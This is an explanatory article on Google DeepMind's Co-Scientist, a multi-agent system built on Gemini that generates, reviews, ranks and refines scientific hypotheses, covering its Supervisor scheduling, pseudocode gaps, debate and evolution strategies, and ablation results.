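# How Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist divides research work among AI agents and how scientists steer it

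## What Co-Scientist is, what it takes in and what it returns

Co-Scientist is a software system from Google that proposes scientific hypotheses. A scientist describes a research question in ordinary language, and the system returns a ranked list of hypotheses, usually with experiments to test them. It also returns a report that groups the best ones into research directions. People then decide which hypotheses to test in the laboratory. The developers present Co-Scientist as a general tool for science, though they have tested it mostly in biomedicine.

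Teams at Google DeepMind, Google Research and Google Cloud built Co-Scientist, with co-authors at Stanford University, Imperial College London, the Houston Methodist hospital and the company Sequome. Gottweis and Natarajan announced it on 19 February 2025 in *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with an AI co-scientist* (2025), and the first preprint, *Towards an AI co-scientist* by Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), appeared the same month. *Nature* received the manuscript on 20 March 2025 and accepted it almost fourteen months later. *Nature* published the paper on 19 May 2026, the same day as a paper on Robin, a comparable system from FutureHouse, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

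*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026), the *Nature* version, includes a study of what each part of the system contributes and laboratory tests of drug combinations as well as single drugs, both of which the 2025 announcement left out. Much of the evidence is older than the publication date suggests. The largest test covers 203 research goals that users had entered by 3 February 2025, before the first preprint appeared.

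Google's Co-Scientist can be confused with Coscientist, an earlier system by Boiko and colleagues that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 and operates laboratory hardware to carry out chemistry experiments. Google's system proposes hypotheses and leaves the experiments to people.

### Models, agents and compute

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. A user gives it some text, called a prompt, and it writes a continuation, which is usually an answer if the prompt is a question. The main study used Google's Gemini 2.0 models.

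An agent here is a language model with a role, a set of prompts for that role and tools such as web search, and it works on one kind of task. Co-Scientist has seven agents, which all run on Gemini 2.0 rather than on separately trained specialist models. The agent that writes hypotheses differs from the agent that reviews them mainly in its instructions and tools. If Gemini 2.0 has some piece of biology wrong, the same error can therefore appear in a hypothesis and again in the review meant to catch it. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that the system inherits its base model's factual mistakes; searching the published literature is one of its main defences.

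Test-time compute is computation used to answer a request rather than to train the model. Game-playing programs made the idea famous. AlphaGo searched through possible continuations before choosing a move in Go, and Libratus used similar methods in poker. Co-Scientist uses its extra computation to write more hypotheses, review them, compare them in pairs and write improved versions. Over a run, the system accumulates text and ratings, including a summary of recurring criticisms that it adds to later prompts. The developers call this feedback within a run "self-improvement", but it does not change Gemini itself.

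### Four components and five criteria

Co-Scientist has four components. The first is a natural-language interface, through which scientists set the goal, revise it and comment on results. The second is a task framework that queues jobs and assigns them to workers. It is asynchronous, meaning that workers do not have to wait for one another, so one hypothesis can be reviewed while another is still being written. The third component is the specialised agents. The fourth is the context memory, a lasting store of hypotheses, reviews, ratings and system state, which lets a long run draw on its earlier results and restart after a failure.

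| Agent | Job |
|---|---|
| Supervisor | Manages the task queue, assigns agents to tasks and allocates computing resources |
| Generation | Writes the initial hypotheses, using literature searches and simulated debates |
| Reflection | Reviews hypotheses for correctness, quality and novelty |
| Ranking | Runs the tournament, a series of pairwise matches that gives each hypothesis a rating |
| Proximity | Estimates how similar hypotheses are, which helps to group them and find duplicates |
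| Evolution | Writes new hypotheses by refining, combining or simplifying highly ranked ones |
| Meta-review | Summarises recurring faults for the other agents and writes the final research overview |

Google DeepMind's launch post, *Co-Scientist* (2026), sorts the six agents below the Supervisor into three phases: generating ideas, debating them and evolving them. These phases overlap in time. The Generation agent can still be adding hypotheses while the Evolution agent reworks those currently ranked highest.

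Unless the scientist adds others, five criteria govern what the system produces:

- Alignment: a hypothesis must fit the goal, preferences and constraints that the scientist set.
- Plausibility: it should have no obvious flaws, and where it contradicts earlier findings it must state the contradiction and justify it.
- Novelty: it should go beyond a summary of existing work.
- Testability: an experiment within the scientist's constraints must be able to check it.
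- Safety: it should not enable harmful or unethical research.

None of the listed criteria requires a hypothesis to be true, since the experiment is meant to test that. Co-Scientist's assessment of novelty is limited because it relies on open-access literature and can miss earlier work behind a paywall. It also has little access to failed experiments, which often go unpublished, so it may treat an idea as new when another laboratory has already tried and abandoned it.

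### From a research goal to a configuration

The input can be a couple of sentences or a long document with hundreds of papers attached. A scientist can include the constraints of a particular laboratory, such as the cells or techniques it has available, and can point the system to a private collection of publications and data. The system turns this material into a research plan configuration, a short structured record of the preferences, attributes and constraints it will use to write and judge hypotheses.

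Gottweis and colleagues illustrate the process with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease in which the nerve cells that control muscles die. Their example concerns the nuclear pore complex, a gateway in the membrane around the cell's nucleus. Molecules enter and leave the nucleus through this complex, which is made of proteins called nucleoporins. Phosphorylation, the attachment of a phosphate group to a protein, can change how that protein behaves and what it binds to.

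The goal is three sentences long. It begins, "Develop a novel hypothesis for the key factor or process which causes ALS", and ties that factor to "phosphorylation of a Nuclear Pore Complex (NPC) nucleoporin". The next sentence reads "Explain mechanism of action in detail." The last asks for "a feasible experiment to test the hypothesis". From this the system extracted the following configuration:

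| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Preferences | A focus on a novel hypothesis, with a detailed account of the mechanism |
| Attributes | Novelty, feasibility |
| Constraints | "should be correct, should be novel" |

The record has little detail. Novelty appears in all three fields, but ALS, phosphorylation and the nuclear pore appear in none. The system also added a constraint that the hypothesis be correct, which the scientist had not explicitly requested. The agents still receive the biological details, because the published prompts have a slot for the goal as well as one for the preferences. The preferences fill the section on what makes a strong hypothesis in a prompt for writing hypotheses, and the section on evaluation criteria in a prompt for comparing two. What the system extracts at this first step therefore affects both how the agents write hypotheses and how they judge them.

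The paper's supplement also includes a hypothesis on the same theme. It proposes that cell stress causes chemical changes, including phosphorylation, in two nucleoporins, Nup98 and Nup62. Those changes would make the pore retain TDP-43, a protein that builds up in the wrong part of the affected nerve cells in most people with ALS. Transport through the pore would then break down. The surrounding text resembles a short grant application, with an introduction, recent findings, a rationale and an experimental plan using motor neurons grown from the stem cells of patients and healthy people.

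The goal printed above this hypothesis concerns a factor that "contributes to ALS progression" and mentions stem cells, while the earlier goal concerns a cause and does not mention them. The configuration and the hypothesis may therefore come from different runs, so the example is best read as a set of samples from each stage. Experts reviewed the example, but the developers warn that it may contain errors and that nobody should take it as a lead for treating ALS.

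At the end of a run, the scientist receives many such hypotheses in ranked order and the research overview. The overview lists promising areas, the reasons each matters and specific experiments to consider. It can also include the names of researchers who might be qualified to review the ideas. The Meta-review agent can rewrite the overview in a standard format, such as the Specific Aims page that opens a grant application to the US National Institutes of Health.

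### The tests and the terms they use

Testing a new hypothesis in the laboratory may take months, so the developers also ran Co-Scientist on problems with known answers. Some came from GPQA diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice questions written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry. The team gave the system each question as if it were a research goal and checked the responses against the answer key. This tests correctness directly, but choosing among listed options is very different from proposing a new hypothesis.

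The team built the second test, the paper QA benchmark, to come closer to real research. It has 200 examples from recent papers on bioRxiv, a server where biologists post papers, generally before peer review. All of the papers appeared after the base model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. The system has to rediscover a hypothesis from each paper, with search results filtered so that it cannot look up the answer. The team also uses these examples to test the Reflection agent. Because the ideas are already public, the developers count them as correct and not novel, so a good reviewer should score them high on correctness and low on novelty. It is safe to assume that the ideas are not novel, but assuming they are correct is generous, because a paper on bioRxiv can be wrong.

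Many of the figures come from ablations, which are experiments that remove or change one component and measure the difference, such as having the Reflection agent review the same ideas with and without web search. An ablation shows what a component contributes on that test with the other components in place. The effect may be larger or smaller on another kind of problem.

Several ablations report an AUC, short for "area under the curve", which measures how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose that someone picks one right and one wrong answer at random. The AUC is the probability that the right one has the higher score, with ties counting as half:

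AUC = P(score of right > score of wrong) + ½ P(the scores are equal)

A score that carries no information has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. At 0.65, the right answer scores higher than the wrong one in about 65 of every 100 pairs. Gottweis and colleagues report AUCs from about 0.52 to 0.65 for the system's correctness reviews, so the reviews do better than chance, but a single review is weak evidence that a hypothesis is right.

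### What is public and who can use it

Google has not released Co-Scientist's source code. The developers cite the code's dependence on the company's internal infrastructure, the computing power it needs and the risks of letting such agents run unmonitored. They instead published a set of prompts and pseudocode (an outline of the program's logic in near-plain English).

The supplement contains eight prompts, although Gottweis and colleagues write that it lists all the prompts the agents use. It includes a prompt for one of the Reflection agent's six kinds of review and prompts for two of the Evolution agent's strategies, of which there are at least six. It has no prompts for the Supervisor or the Proximity agent. An outside group could build something similar from this material and the publicly available Gemini models, but it could not repeat the published measurements on the same system.

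Google has widened access to the system slowly. In February 2025 it invited research organisations to apply to a Trusted Tester Program. In May 2026 Kohli and Matias's *Gemini for Science* introduced Hypothesis Generation, an experimental tool for individual researchers built with Co-Scientist, and said that Google would open it gradually. As of late August 2026 researchers could still request access only through an interest form, and Google's *How to research with Hypothesis Generation* warned that filling it in did not guarantee access. Google Labs, the company's site for trial products, still listed the tool as an experiment in late September, and Google appears to have announced no wider opening since.

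Scientists with access start with an interview, in which an agent helps them define the research challenge, the areas to explore and their preferences. They can read the resulting specification before starting a run. Each run may take several hours, and Google allows each user three standard runs and one longer, "advanced" run at a time. The finished report ranks the proposals by Elo rating, a scoring method used in chess, and sorts them into "High Potential" and "Non-Viable". The published measurements come mainly from the Gemini 2.0 version, so they may not describe how the tool performs today.

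Google Cloud's *Accelerate research and development with Co-Scientist agent* describes a separate version for businesses within Gemini Enterprise, the company's AI service for organisations. Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* lists Co-Scientist among products not yet generally released. Early users include the drug company Daiichi Sankyo, Bayer Crop Science and the US national laboratories.

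## How the Supervisor hands out work

The Supervisor manages Co-Scientist's task queue and determines when a run should stop, but it does not write or judge hypotheses. Gottweis and colleagues describe this control structure in the prose of their Methods and again in pseudocode. The pseudocode is easier to start with because it is simpler and more definite, but it leaves out much of what the Methods describe.

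### From the goal to the tournament

A run starts when the Supervisor turns the scientist's goal into a research plan and saves it in the context memory (called "shared memory" in the pseudocode). The Supervisor then adds a single task to the queue, for the Generation agent to write the initial hypotheses. After that, it repeatedly takes the next task from the queue, runs the agent that handles it, and looks at the result.

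The Supervisor queues new tasks as results come in. When a new hypothesis appears, it queues a review by the Reflection agent. When the review is complete, it queues a task for the Ranking agent to enter the hypothesis in the tournament. The agents leave hypotheses, reviews and ratings in the shared memory for the next agent to use, and do not converse with one another.

The ALS hypothesis from the supplement, in which stressed cells trap TDP-43 at the nuclear pore, can show the route. The published samples fit the steps in the pseudocode:

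1. The Generation agent searches the literature, writes the hypothesis and saves it to the shared list. The hypothesis has no review and no rating yet.
2. The Supervisor queues a review task that carries the hypothesis's identifier.
3. The Reflection agent retrieves the hypothesis, searches the web for evidence and writes a full review. It then splits the hypothesis into assumptions and checks them one at a time.
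4. The Supervisor queues a task to enter the hypothesis in the tournament.
5. The Ranking agent checks that the hypothesis has no rating and gives it the standard starting rating of 1200. It can now face other hypotheses in matches.

The sample review lists six assumptions. It calls the idea that stress modifies the two proteins plausible, but it finds no strong reason why motor neurons should be harmed more than other cells, which any account of ALS has to explain. That objection doesn't affect steps 4 and 5 of the pseudocode, because every reviewed hypothesis goes into the tournament, however bad its review.

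The sample also suggests that step 1 can build on an earlier idea. The supplement presents the text as an initial hypothesis, but the text's rationale describes narrowing down an earlier idea about how proteins condense into droplets. One of the Generation agent's prompts has an optional slot for an existing hypothesis, which may be how the earlier idea got in.

### When the queue is empty

A hypothesis entering the tournament creates no further task, so the queue eventually empties. When it does, the Supervisor always queues tournament matches. If the quality of the hypotheses has stopped improving, it also asks the Evolution agent to rework the top five. If enough time has passed, it asks the Meta-review agent to summarise recurring criticisms for the other agents. On a similar timer, it asks for the final research overview, which draws on the top ten hypotheses.

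The Supervisor assigns matches by default because they rank the existing ideas. Reworking ideas takes more work, since each new version has to be reviewed and enter the tournament at a rating of 1200. In the pseudocode, the Supervisor assigns that work only after the existing ideas have stopped getting better.

Two caps end the run, one on the number of hypotheses and one on the number of matches per hypothesis. The loop continues only while both of these conditions hold:

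number of hypotheses < maximum hypotheses

matches per hypothesis < maximum matches per hypothesis

The run therefore stops when it reaches either cap. Gottweis and colleagues do not give the values. In a hypothetical run, 100 hypotheses with an average of 10 matches each would need 100 × 10 ÷ 2 = 500 matches, because each match involves two hypotheses. Higher caps allow a longer run, and longer runs were associated with higher ratings in the developers' tests.

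The match cap is ambiguous because "matches per hypothesis" could mean the average, lowest or highest count. If it means the average, adding hypotheses moves the run further from the cap. For example, if 100 hypotheses have had 9 matches each and the Evolution agent adds 20 new ones, the average drops to 7.5. If the cap applies to the highest count, a single hypothesis with many matches could end the run when new ones have had hardly any.

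The cap on hypotheses can also stop a run too early, because the loop checks the cap after every task and counts a hypothesis as soon as an agent saves it. If a batch of reworked ideas brought the total to the limit, the run would stop before the Reflection agent had reviewed any of them. A working system would need to finish the outstanding reviews and matches first.

### Running several tasks at once

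The loop in the pseudocode runs one task at a time, but the Methods describe asynchronous workers, which are separate programs that run without waiting for one another. In a fixed pipeline, by contrast, every hypothesis has to finish one stage before any of them starts the next.

The timeline below compares the two for three hypotheses, A, B and C, and two workers. The durations are invented. Writing a hypothesis or running a match takes 10 minutes. Reviewing B or C also takes 10 minutes, but reviewing A takes 40.

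| Minutes | Asynchronous, worker 1 | Asynchronous, worker 2 | Pipeline, worker 1 | Pipeline, worker 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | Writes A | Writes B | Writes A | Writes B |
| 10–20 | Reviews A | Reviews B | Writes C | Idle |
| 20–30 | Reviews A | Writes C | Reviews A | Reviews B |
| 30–40 | Reviews A | Reviews C | Reviews A | Reviews C |
| 40–50 | Reviews A | Match, B against C | Reviews A | Idle |
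| 50–60 | Free | Free | Reviews A | Idle |
| 60–70 | Free | Free | Match, B against C | Idle |

The same work takes 50 minutes instead of 70 because the slow review of A no longer delays B and C.

A drawback of running tasks asynchronously is that results depend partly on timing. By the time A enters the tournament, B and C have already played each other and their ratings have changed. In another run, A's review might finish first, and the early matches would be different. Two runs on the same goal could therefore produce different rankings even if every agent wrote the same text both times.

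The Supervisor also has to choose which kind of work to give to free workers. According to the Methods, it periodically calculates how many hypotheses exist, how many still need a review and how far the tournament has progressed. It also compares the ways of producing ideas, such as writing new ones with the Generation agent and improving old ones with the Evolution agent. It uses these statistics to weight the agents, then samples from them to decide which ones the workers run.

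Gottweis and colleagues do not publish the weights or the rule that sets them. In ordinary weighted sampling, the chance of choosing an agent is its share of the total weight:

P(agent) = weight of that agent ÷ sum of all the weights

Suppose many hypotheses are waiting for review, and the Supervisor gives Reflection a weight of 6, Ranking 3 and Evolution 1. Reflection would get about 60% of the new tasks and Evolution about 10%. Because the Supervisor samples tasks by weight, Evolution still gets an occasional turn, whereas a rule that always picked the most urgent job could leave it without work for hours. If the Supervisor rates the sources of ideas by their tournament results, which seems likely, then a bias in the tournament judging would also affect how it allocates computation.

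Google DeepMind's launch post calls the Supervisor a "freeform planner" that breaks a research goal into steps and coordinates agents in parallel. This sounds like a language model that writes its own plan, whereas the paper's pseudocode contains a handful of fixed rules and its Methods section describes a scheduler driven by statistics. The post may describe a newer version than the one in the main study. It also reports that most of the system's computation goes on verifying hypotheses. This fits the pseudocode, where one request to a model can produce a hypothesis but checking it takes a web search, a review and a separate test of each assumption.

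### Context memory and restarts

In the pseudocode, the shared memory holds the research plan, the hypotheses, their ratings and reviews, and the latest summary of recurring criticisms. According to the Methods section, the system also periodically saves the Supervisor's statistics and the state of the agents to this memory.

If a worker or a whole machine fails, the saved records show which hypotheses exist and which lack a review or a rating. The Supervisor could use these records to work out what remains to be done. It would lose only the work since the last save and any half-finished tasks. However, the pseudocode has no restart routine and does not save the task queue to the shared memory, so a programmer would have to add both.

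Judging by the published design, the memory is a store of text and numbers that affects the run only when an agent or the Supervisor reads from it. Gottweis and colleagues go further, describing the memory and the cycle of improvement together as working like "an emergent internal model of the scientific research process".

### What the pseudocode leaves out

Gottweis and colleagues call the pseudocode comprehensive. It is a useful outline, but it differs from the Methods at almost every point where the system is supposed to adapt:

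| Part of the design | Methods and safety note | Pseudocode |
|---|---|---|
| Running tasks | Workers run at the same time | The loop runs one task and waits |
| Choosing tasks | The Supervisor weights and samples agents | The Supervisor takes the next task in the queue |
| New ideas | The Generation agent keeps exploring new areas | The Generation agent runs once, at the start |
| Reworking ideas | The Evolution agent works continuously | The Evolution agent runs when the queue is empty and quality has stalled |
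| Weak hypotheses | An initial review can discard them | Every reviewed hypothesis enters the tournament |
| Similarity | The Proximity agent's graph helps to choose matches | A function updates the graph, but nothing calls it |
| Recurring criticisms | The system adds them to later prompts | The system saves them, but no agent reads them |
| Final overview | The Meta-review agent writes it at the end | A timer triggers it, and only when the queue is empty |
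| Scientists' input | Scientists can add reviews, ideas and changes to the goal | No step |
| Safety | The system screens the goal and each hypothesis | No step |

Some of the gaps are probably simplifications, but others would cause problems if someone copied the pseudocode literally. The Generation agent queues a review for each hypothesis it writes, and so does the Supervisor's follow-up rule. After each review, the Reflection agent and the Supervisor both queue the hypothesis for entry into the tournament. If all these rules apply every time, one hypothesis gets two reviews, and the Ranking agent receives four requests to enter it.

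The duplicate check keeps the three extra requests from resetting the hypothesis's rating to 1200. If the hypothesis already has a rating, the Ranking agent prints a warning and stops. The reviews have no such check, so the system would run every review twice, including the web searches. The duplicate check could also fail once workers run in parallel. One worker might find no rating and pause while another enters the hypothesis and runs a match. The first worker would then overwrite the new rating with 1200. Programmers usually prevent this by locking a record while one worker is changing it.

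The way a run ends also needs improvement. The loop stops when it reaches a cap, and if the timer has not yet triggered an overview, the scientist gets no report. When the timer does trigger one, the Supervisor both queues the overview as a task and calls the overview function directly, so it may produce the report twice.

Anyone rebuilding the system would have to choose the two caps, the timers, a test for when quality has "stopped improving", rules for weighting the agents and discarding weak hypotheses, and a schedule for updating the similarity graph. The published function compares every pair of hypotheses, which takes n(n − 1) ÷ 2 comparisons for n hypotheses, or 4,950 for 100 and 499,500 for 1,000. It would be sensible to compare only new hypotheses with the existing ones. Rebuilders would have to work from the prose description to add the safety screens and a way for scientists to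 step in during a run.

It is hard to say how much the missing scheduling rules matter. The ablations cover the six agents that the Supervisor directs, but not the Supervisor itself, and Gottweis and colleagues report no test of the weighted scheduler against a plain queue or a fixed pipeline. The scheduler may well save time, as in the timeline above, but no published measurement shows whether it leads to better hypotheses.

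### What "multi-agent" means here

Co-Scientist's agents all run on Gemini 2.0, so whether they count as a team or as a single model following a workflow depends on the definition. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) defines a single-agent system as one in which a single instance of a language model controls all the planning and action in one sequential loop. A multi-agent system has several agents, each backed by a language model, that communicate through messages, shared memory or a central coordinator. Co-Scientist has both a shared memory and a coordinator, so it is a multi-agent system by this definition.

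Other definitions are based on what controls the work. Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents* contrasts workflows, in which code written in advance directs the model, with agents, which direct their own work. The pseudocode is a workflow by that standard, since a fixed rule sends each new hypothesis to review and each reviewed one to the tournament. *Do More Agents Help?* (2026) separates fixed workflows from those that create agents and assign roles during a run. Co-Scientist falls somewhere between the two because its roles are fixed but, according to the Methods, the Supervisor changes how often each one gets work.

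A mathematical argument also supports the word "workflow". *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) calls a system homogeneous if all its agents use the same base model, and proves that under certain conditions one agent can imitate such a system exactly. The single agent keeps one long conversation and switches to each role's instructions in turn. At every step, the model receives the same instructions and history as in the multi-agent system, so each possible reply has the same probability. By induction, each whole transcript also has the same probability.

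A single agent that imitates several can also cost less to run. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and within one conversation a model can reuse its stored calculations for tokens it has already read. Suppose three roles work in turn from a 10,000-token document, and the first two each add 1,000 tokens. Separate agents that share no stored calculations read 10,000, 11,000 and 12,000 tokens, or 33,000 in all. A single agent reads the document and each addition once, for a total of 12,000. In experiments on coding, mathematics, question answering and planning, *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* found that the single agent performed about as well as the multi-agent versions at lower cost.

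The proof does not fit Co-Scientist exactly. It assumes that tools always return the same result for the same input, but a web search can return different pages on different days. It also assumes that the choice of the next step depends only on the visible history and the tools' outputs, but Co-Scientist uses timers and its workers finish in an unpredictable order. Finally, it assumes that every role sees the same history, but Co-Scientist's published prompts give each role only a selection. For example, a tournament judge receives the goal, the criteria, two hypotheses and their reviews, but not the work that led to them.

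That separation is a good reason to call the agents a team. A reviewer that has not read the author's reasoning may be less likely to follow it, even if both use the same model. Separate agents can also work in parallel, unlike a single conversation. Kim and colleagues found a further advantage in central coordination when they tested 260 combinations of model, task and system design with the same tools, prompts and computing budgets. Errors grew 17.2-fold in systems whose agents worked independently, but 4.4-fold where a coordinator checked the work before combining it.

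In the same experiments, multi-agent systems did up to 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which splits easily into parts, but up to 70% worse on planning tasks where each step depended on the last. Co-Scientist's work looks more like the financial task, because the agents can write and review many hypotheses separately. This is only an analogy, though, because none of the six benchmarks involved proposing scientific hypotheses.

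Researchers who studied multi-agent systems before language models tend to expect more of an agent. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) lists autonomy, meaning control over its own actions and internal state, among an agent's classic properties. Co-Scientist's agents have a little autonomy. For example, a simulated debate can end after three turns or continue to ten, depending on how the discussion goes. But the Supervisor decides when each agent runs, and most of the information an agent uses is in the shared memory. La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues object in *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* that cooperation in such systems is often scripted and that the agents usually take turns. Co-Scientist, as the Methods section describes it, avoids turn-taking between agents, but their cooperation is still scripted.

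Wooldridge, in *Rethinking Multi-agent Systems in the Era of LLMs*, recalls that the field began with the image of a team of experts in different fields solving a problem that none could solve alone. Co-Scientist also divides work among its agents, but their expertise differs much less because they share a base model. "Multi-agent" fairly describes how the software is organised, but the agents are not independent experts.

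Gottweis and colleagues write that Co-Scientist can run on other models or on a combination of them, so a developer could have one model write the hypotheses and another review them. Their ablations include neither that arrangement nor a single agent that takes on all the roles.

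## How hypotheses are written and rewritten

Two of Co-Scientist's agents write hypotheses. The Generation agent can start with only the scientist's goal, while the Evolution agent always starts from hypotheses the system already has.

### Four ways to start

Gottweis and colleagues give the Generation agent four strategies. In the most conventional, a literature search, the agent searches the web, reads and summarises the articles it finds, and searches again. It then receives a prompt containing the goal, the scientist's preferences, and the articles with its notes on them. It uses these to write a hypothesis for experts in the field, naming the entities involved, the mechanism and the expected outcome.

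Another strategy builds a hypothesis out of smaller assumptions. The agent looks for intermediate claims that would lead to a discovery if they were true, splits them into sub-assumptions, and assembles the pieces. The ALS hypothesis that the Generation agent produced breaks down into a chain of this kind:

1. Stress inside the cell chemically alters two proteins of the nuclear pore, Nup98 and Nup62.
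2. The altered pore holds on to the protein TDP-43.
3. Transport through the pore breaks down.
4. The breakdown damages motor neurons and contributes to ALS.

A laboratory could test each of these separately. Writing them out also shows how much the whole idea depends on every link, because the chance that all four hold is a product:

P(all four) = P(1) × P(2, given 1) × P(3, given 1 and 2) × P(4, given 1 to 3)

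If each step in a four-step mechanism had an 80% chance of being correct given that the earlier steps were, the whole mechanism would have about a 41% chance of being correct. A long mechanism can therefore seem convincing at every step and still probably be wrong.

In the strategy called research expansion, the agent reads the existing hypotheses and the Meta-review agent's overview and feedback, then looks for areas the hypotheses don't cover. For instance, if most of the ALS ideas concerned Nup98 and Nup62, it might turn to other proteins in the pore. This strategy needs earlier results, so it cannot produce the first batch of hypotheses.

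The remaining strategy is the simulated debate, for which the supplement includes the full prompt.

### Inside a simulated debate

The prompt describes a discussion among experts, but one model writes every turn. On each call, the software gives the model the transcript so far, and the model adds the next contribution. The prompt also includes the research goal, the scientist's preferences and the desired attributes, such as novelty.

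In the first turn of the debate, the model proposes three different hypotheses. In later turns, it can ask clarifying questions, and it judges the proposals on their fit with the attributes, their usefulness and their level of detail. It also suggests improvements and ends each turn with a refined version of the hypothesis. The debate usually lasts three to five turns and never more than ten. The model ends it by writing "HYPOTHESIS", followed by a self-contained statement of the final idea.

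A debate starts with three ideas and ends with one saved hypothesis. The other two ideas either contribute something to that hypothesis or are dropped, without going through the Reflection agent's review or the tournament. The three ideas are also not independent, because the model writes them in a single turn and can draw on the first when it writes the second.

Experiments on similar discussions give some reason to worry about this. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents discuss research topics in AI and write one proposal per session. They ran 50 sessions on each of 20 topics for every arrangement they tested, mostly with DeepSeek-V3. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct ideas a set effectively contains. Groups of agents playing early-career researchers scored 8.08, while groups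 playing experts from different fields scored 4.65. However, a model acting as judge rated the expert groups' proposals slightly higher for quality, at 8.50 out of 10 against 7.88.

Co-Scientist's debaters also play experts, but the published debate prompt gives none of them seniority. Chen and colleagues blame low variety on the combination of expertise and hierarchy. In a further test without hierarchy, they found that senior personas produced more variety than junior ones. However, the Co-Scientist prompt tells participants to be collaborative as well as bold, and rushing to agree was a common failure in the experiments.

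Running many debates separately might not solve the problem, because the sessions in these experiments were also separate and still produced similar proposals. "Blind writing", in which each agent drafts an idea before reading anyone else's, did help at the start. A developer could apply this to Co-Scientist's debate by requesting each of the three opening proposals in a separate call.

### Six ways to rework an idea

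The Evolution agent has six strategies. The examples in the table are invented, and apply each one to the ALS hypothesis.

| Strategy | What the agent does | Possible result for the ALS idea |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Finds weak points, searches the literature and fills gaps in the reasoning | Adds evidence on why motor neurons might be more vulnerable than other cells |
| Feasibility | Repairs faulty assumptions and makes the idea more coherent and practical | Replaces a difficult measurement with one that the laboratory can already make |
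| Inspiration | Writes a new hypothesis prompted by one or more leading ones | Proposes that stress disables a protein that carries cargo through the pore |
| Combination | Joins the best parts of several leading hypotheses | Adds a rival idea about protein clumps blocking the pore |
| Simplification | Strips an idea down so that it is easier to test | Drops Nup98 and tests Nup62 alone |
| Out-of-the-box thinking | Moves away from a set of hypotheses to produce a different one | Looks for a similar failure at the pores of another part of the cell |

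The supplement has prompts for the feasibility and out-of-the-box strategies. The feasibility prompt gives the model a single hypothesis. The model has to introduce the field, summarise recent findings, argue that current technology makes the idea achievable, and then propose a practical alternative that is still novel. The out-of-the-box prompt gives the model several hypotheses. The model must not simply add them together and has to reason by analogy to reach one new idea.

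That kind of specific instruction seems to matter. In *Another Turn, Better Output?*, Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025) had four language models rewrite scientific ideas over 12 turns, showing each model only its own previous version. When asked for something "more novel and surprising", most of the models moved far from the original idea. On a scale where 0 means no change in meaning, Claude Sonnet 4 had drifted by 0.734 by the last turn, though Llama 3.1 8B had drifted by only 0.384. A plain request to "refine" the idea kept the search narrow. Requests for novelty also made ideas less feasible over time, whereas requests for practicality made them clearer and more feasible. Six narrower rewriting prompts therefore probably serve Co-Scientist better than a single all-purpose one would, and it makes sense that its feasibility and out-of-the-box prompts push ideas in opposite directions.

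Whichever strategy it uses, the Evolution agent adds its version to the pool as a new hypothesis and leaves the original unchanged. Gottweis and colleagues chose this rule to protect good hypotheses from worse revisions. For example, the agent might simplify the ALS idea and remove the one step that explained why TDP-43 gets stuck. If the new text replaced the old, the system would lose the better hypothesis and might attach its rating to the worse one. Instead, the original keeps its text and rating, and the simplified version has to win its own matches.

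This protection works only if the tournament ranks a damaged rewrite below its parent. A rewrite that reads more smoothly but contains a new error could overtake its parent if the judge favours polished writing. The parent would remain in the pool but appear below it in the list the scientist reads. Length doesn't reliably indicate quality either. In experiments by Javaji and colleagues, Llama's final texts grew to over 16 times their original length when the goal was novelty, although the model had mostly stopped producing new phrases by then.

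### Telling the two agents apart

Co-Scientist's published design divides work between the Generation and Evolution agents less clearly than Google Cloud's product documentation does. In the documentation, Generation forms initial hypotheses and Evolution refines the top-ranked ones.

| | Generation agent | Evolution agent |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs it needs | The goal and preferences | The goal, preferences and at least one existing hypothesis |
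| Inputs it may also use | Articles, existing hypotheses, the research overview | Articles found by new searches |
| When it starts | First task of the run | After the tournament has produced some ratings |
| Main purpose | To cover different possible answers | To improve the leading answers or depart from them |

The most reliable difference between the Generation and Evolution agents is that only Generation can work with an empty pool of hypotheses. Timing is a less reliable difference because, according to the Methods section, both agents keep working throughout the run.

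Purpose doesn't reliably distinguish Generation from Evolution either. Generation's research expansion strategy starts by reading existing hypotheses, while Evolution's out-of-the-box thinking strategy prompts the agent to write a new idea rather than correct an old one. The two strategies could easily produce the same hypothesis from the same pool. When the system includes an existing hypothesis to build on in Generation's literature prompt, the agent does much the same job as Evolution's grounding strategy.

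The ALS sample may be an example of this overlap, since either agent could have written it. Gottweis and colleagues present it as the Generation agent's work, but its layout follows the sequence in the Evolution agent's feasibility prompt more closely than anything in the Generation agent's literature prompt.

Which agent wrote a hypothesis makes little difference to a scientist using the system, but it matters more for interpreting the ablations. Removing the Evolution agent does not remove all rewriting, because debates still refine their proposals and the Generation agent can still build on earlier ideas.

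### What each agent contributes

No generation strategy dominated. When Gottweis and colleagues broke down the results on GPQA diamond, the two largest contributions were 13.8% and 13.0%. If those are shares of a total, the breakdown had at least eight entries, so it was finer than the four strategies described above. An even spread is a reason to keep several strategies, since no single one could obviously replace the rest. But it doesn't show that every strategy is necessary, because two strategies might often find the same answer, and the system could then drop one and lose very little.

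The developers tested the Evolution agent by comparing the system with and without it on 134 GPQA questions. Adding the agent raised precision from 70.9% to 75.4%, or from 95 to 101 correct answers. The 95% interval for the gain runs from −2 to 11 percentage points, so the data are consistent with a useful improvement, no improvement or a small loss. GPQA is also an odd test for this agent because each multiple-choice question has one fixed answer, so a rewrite helps only if it changes a wrong choice to the right one. Making an experiment cheaper or an explanation more original would not raise the score.

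The Evolution agent helped more on the paper QA benchmark, in which the system tries to rediscover hypotheses from recent biology papers. With Evolution, the average maximum quality score rose from 4.7 to 5.6, though the interval for that gain (0.05 to 1.7) barely excludes zero.

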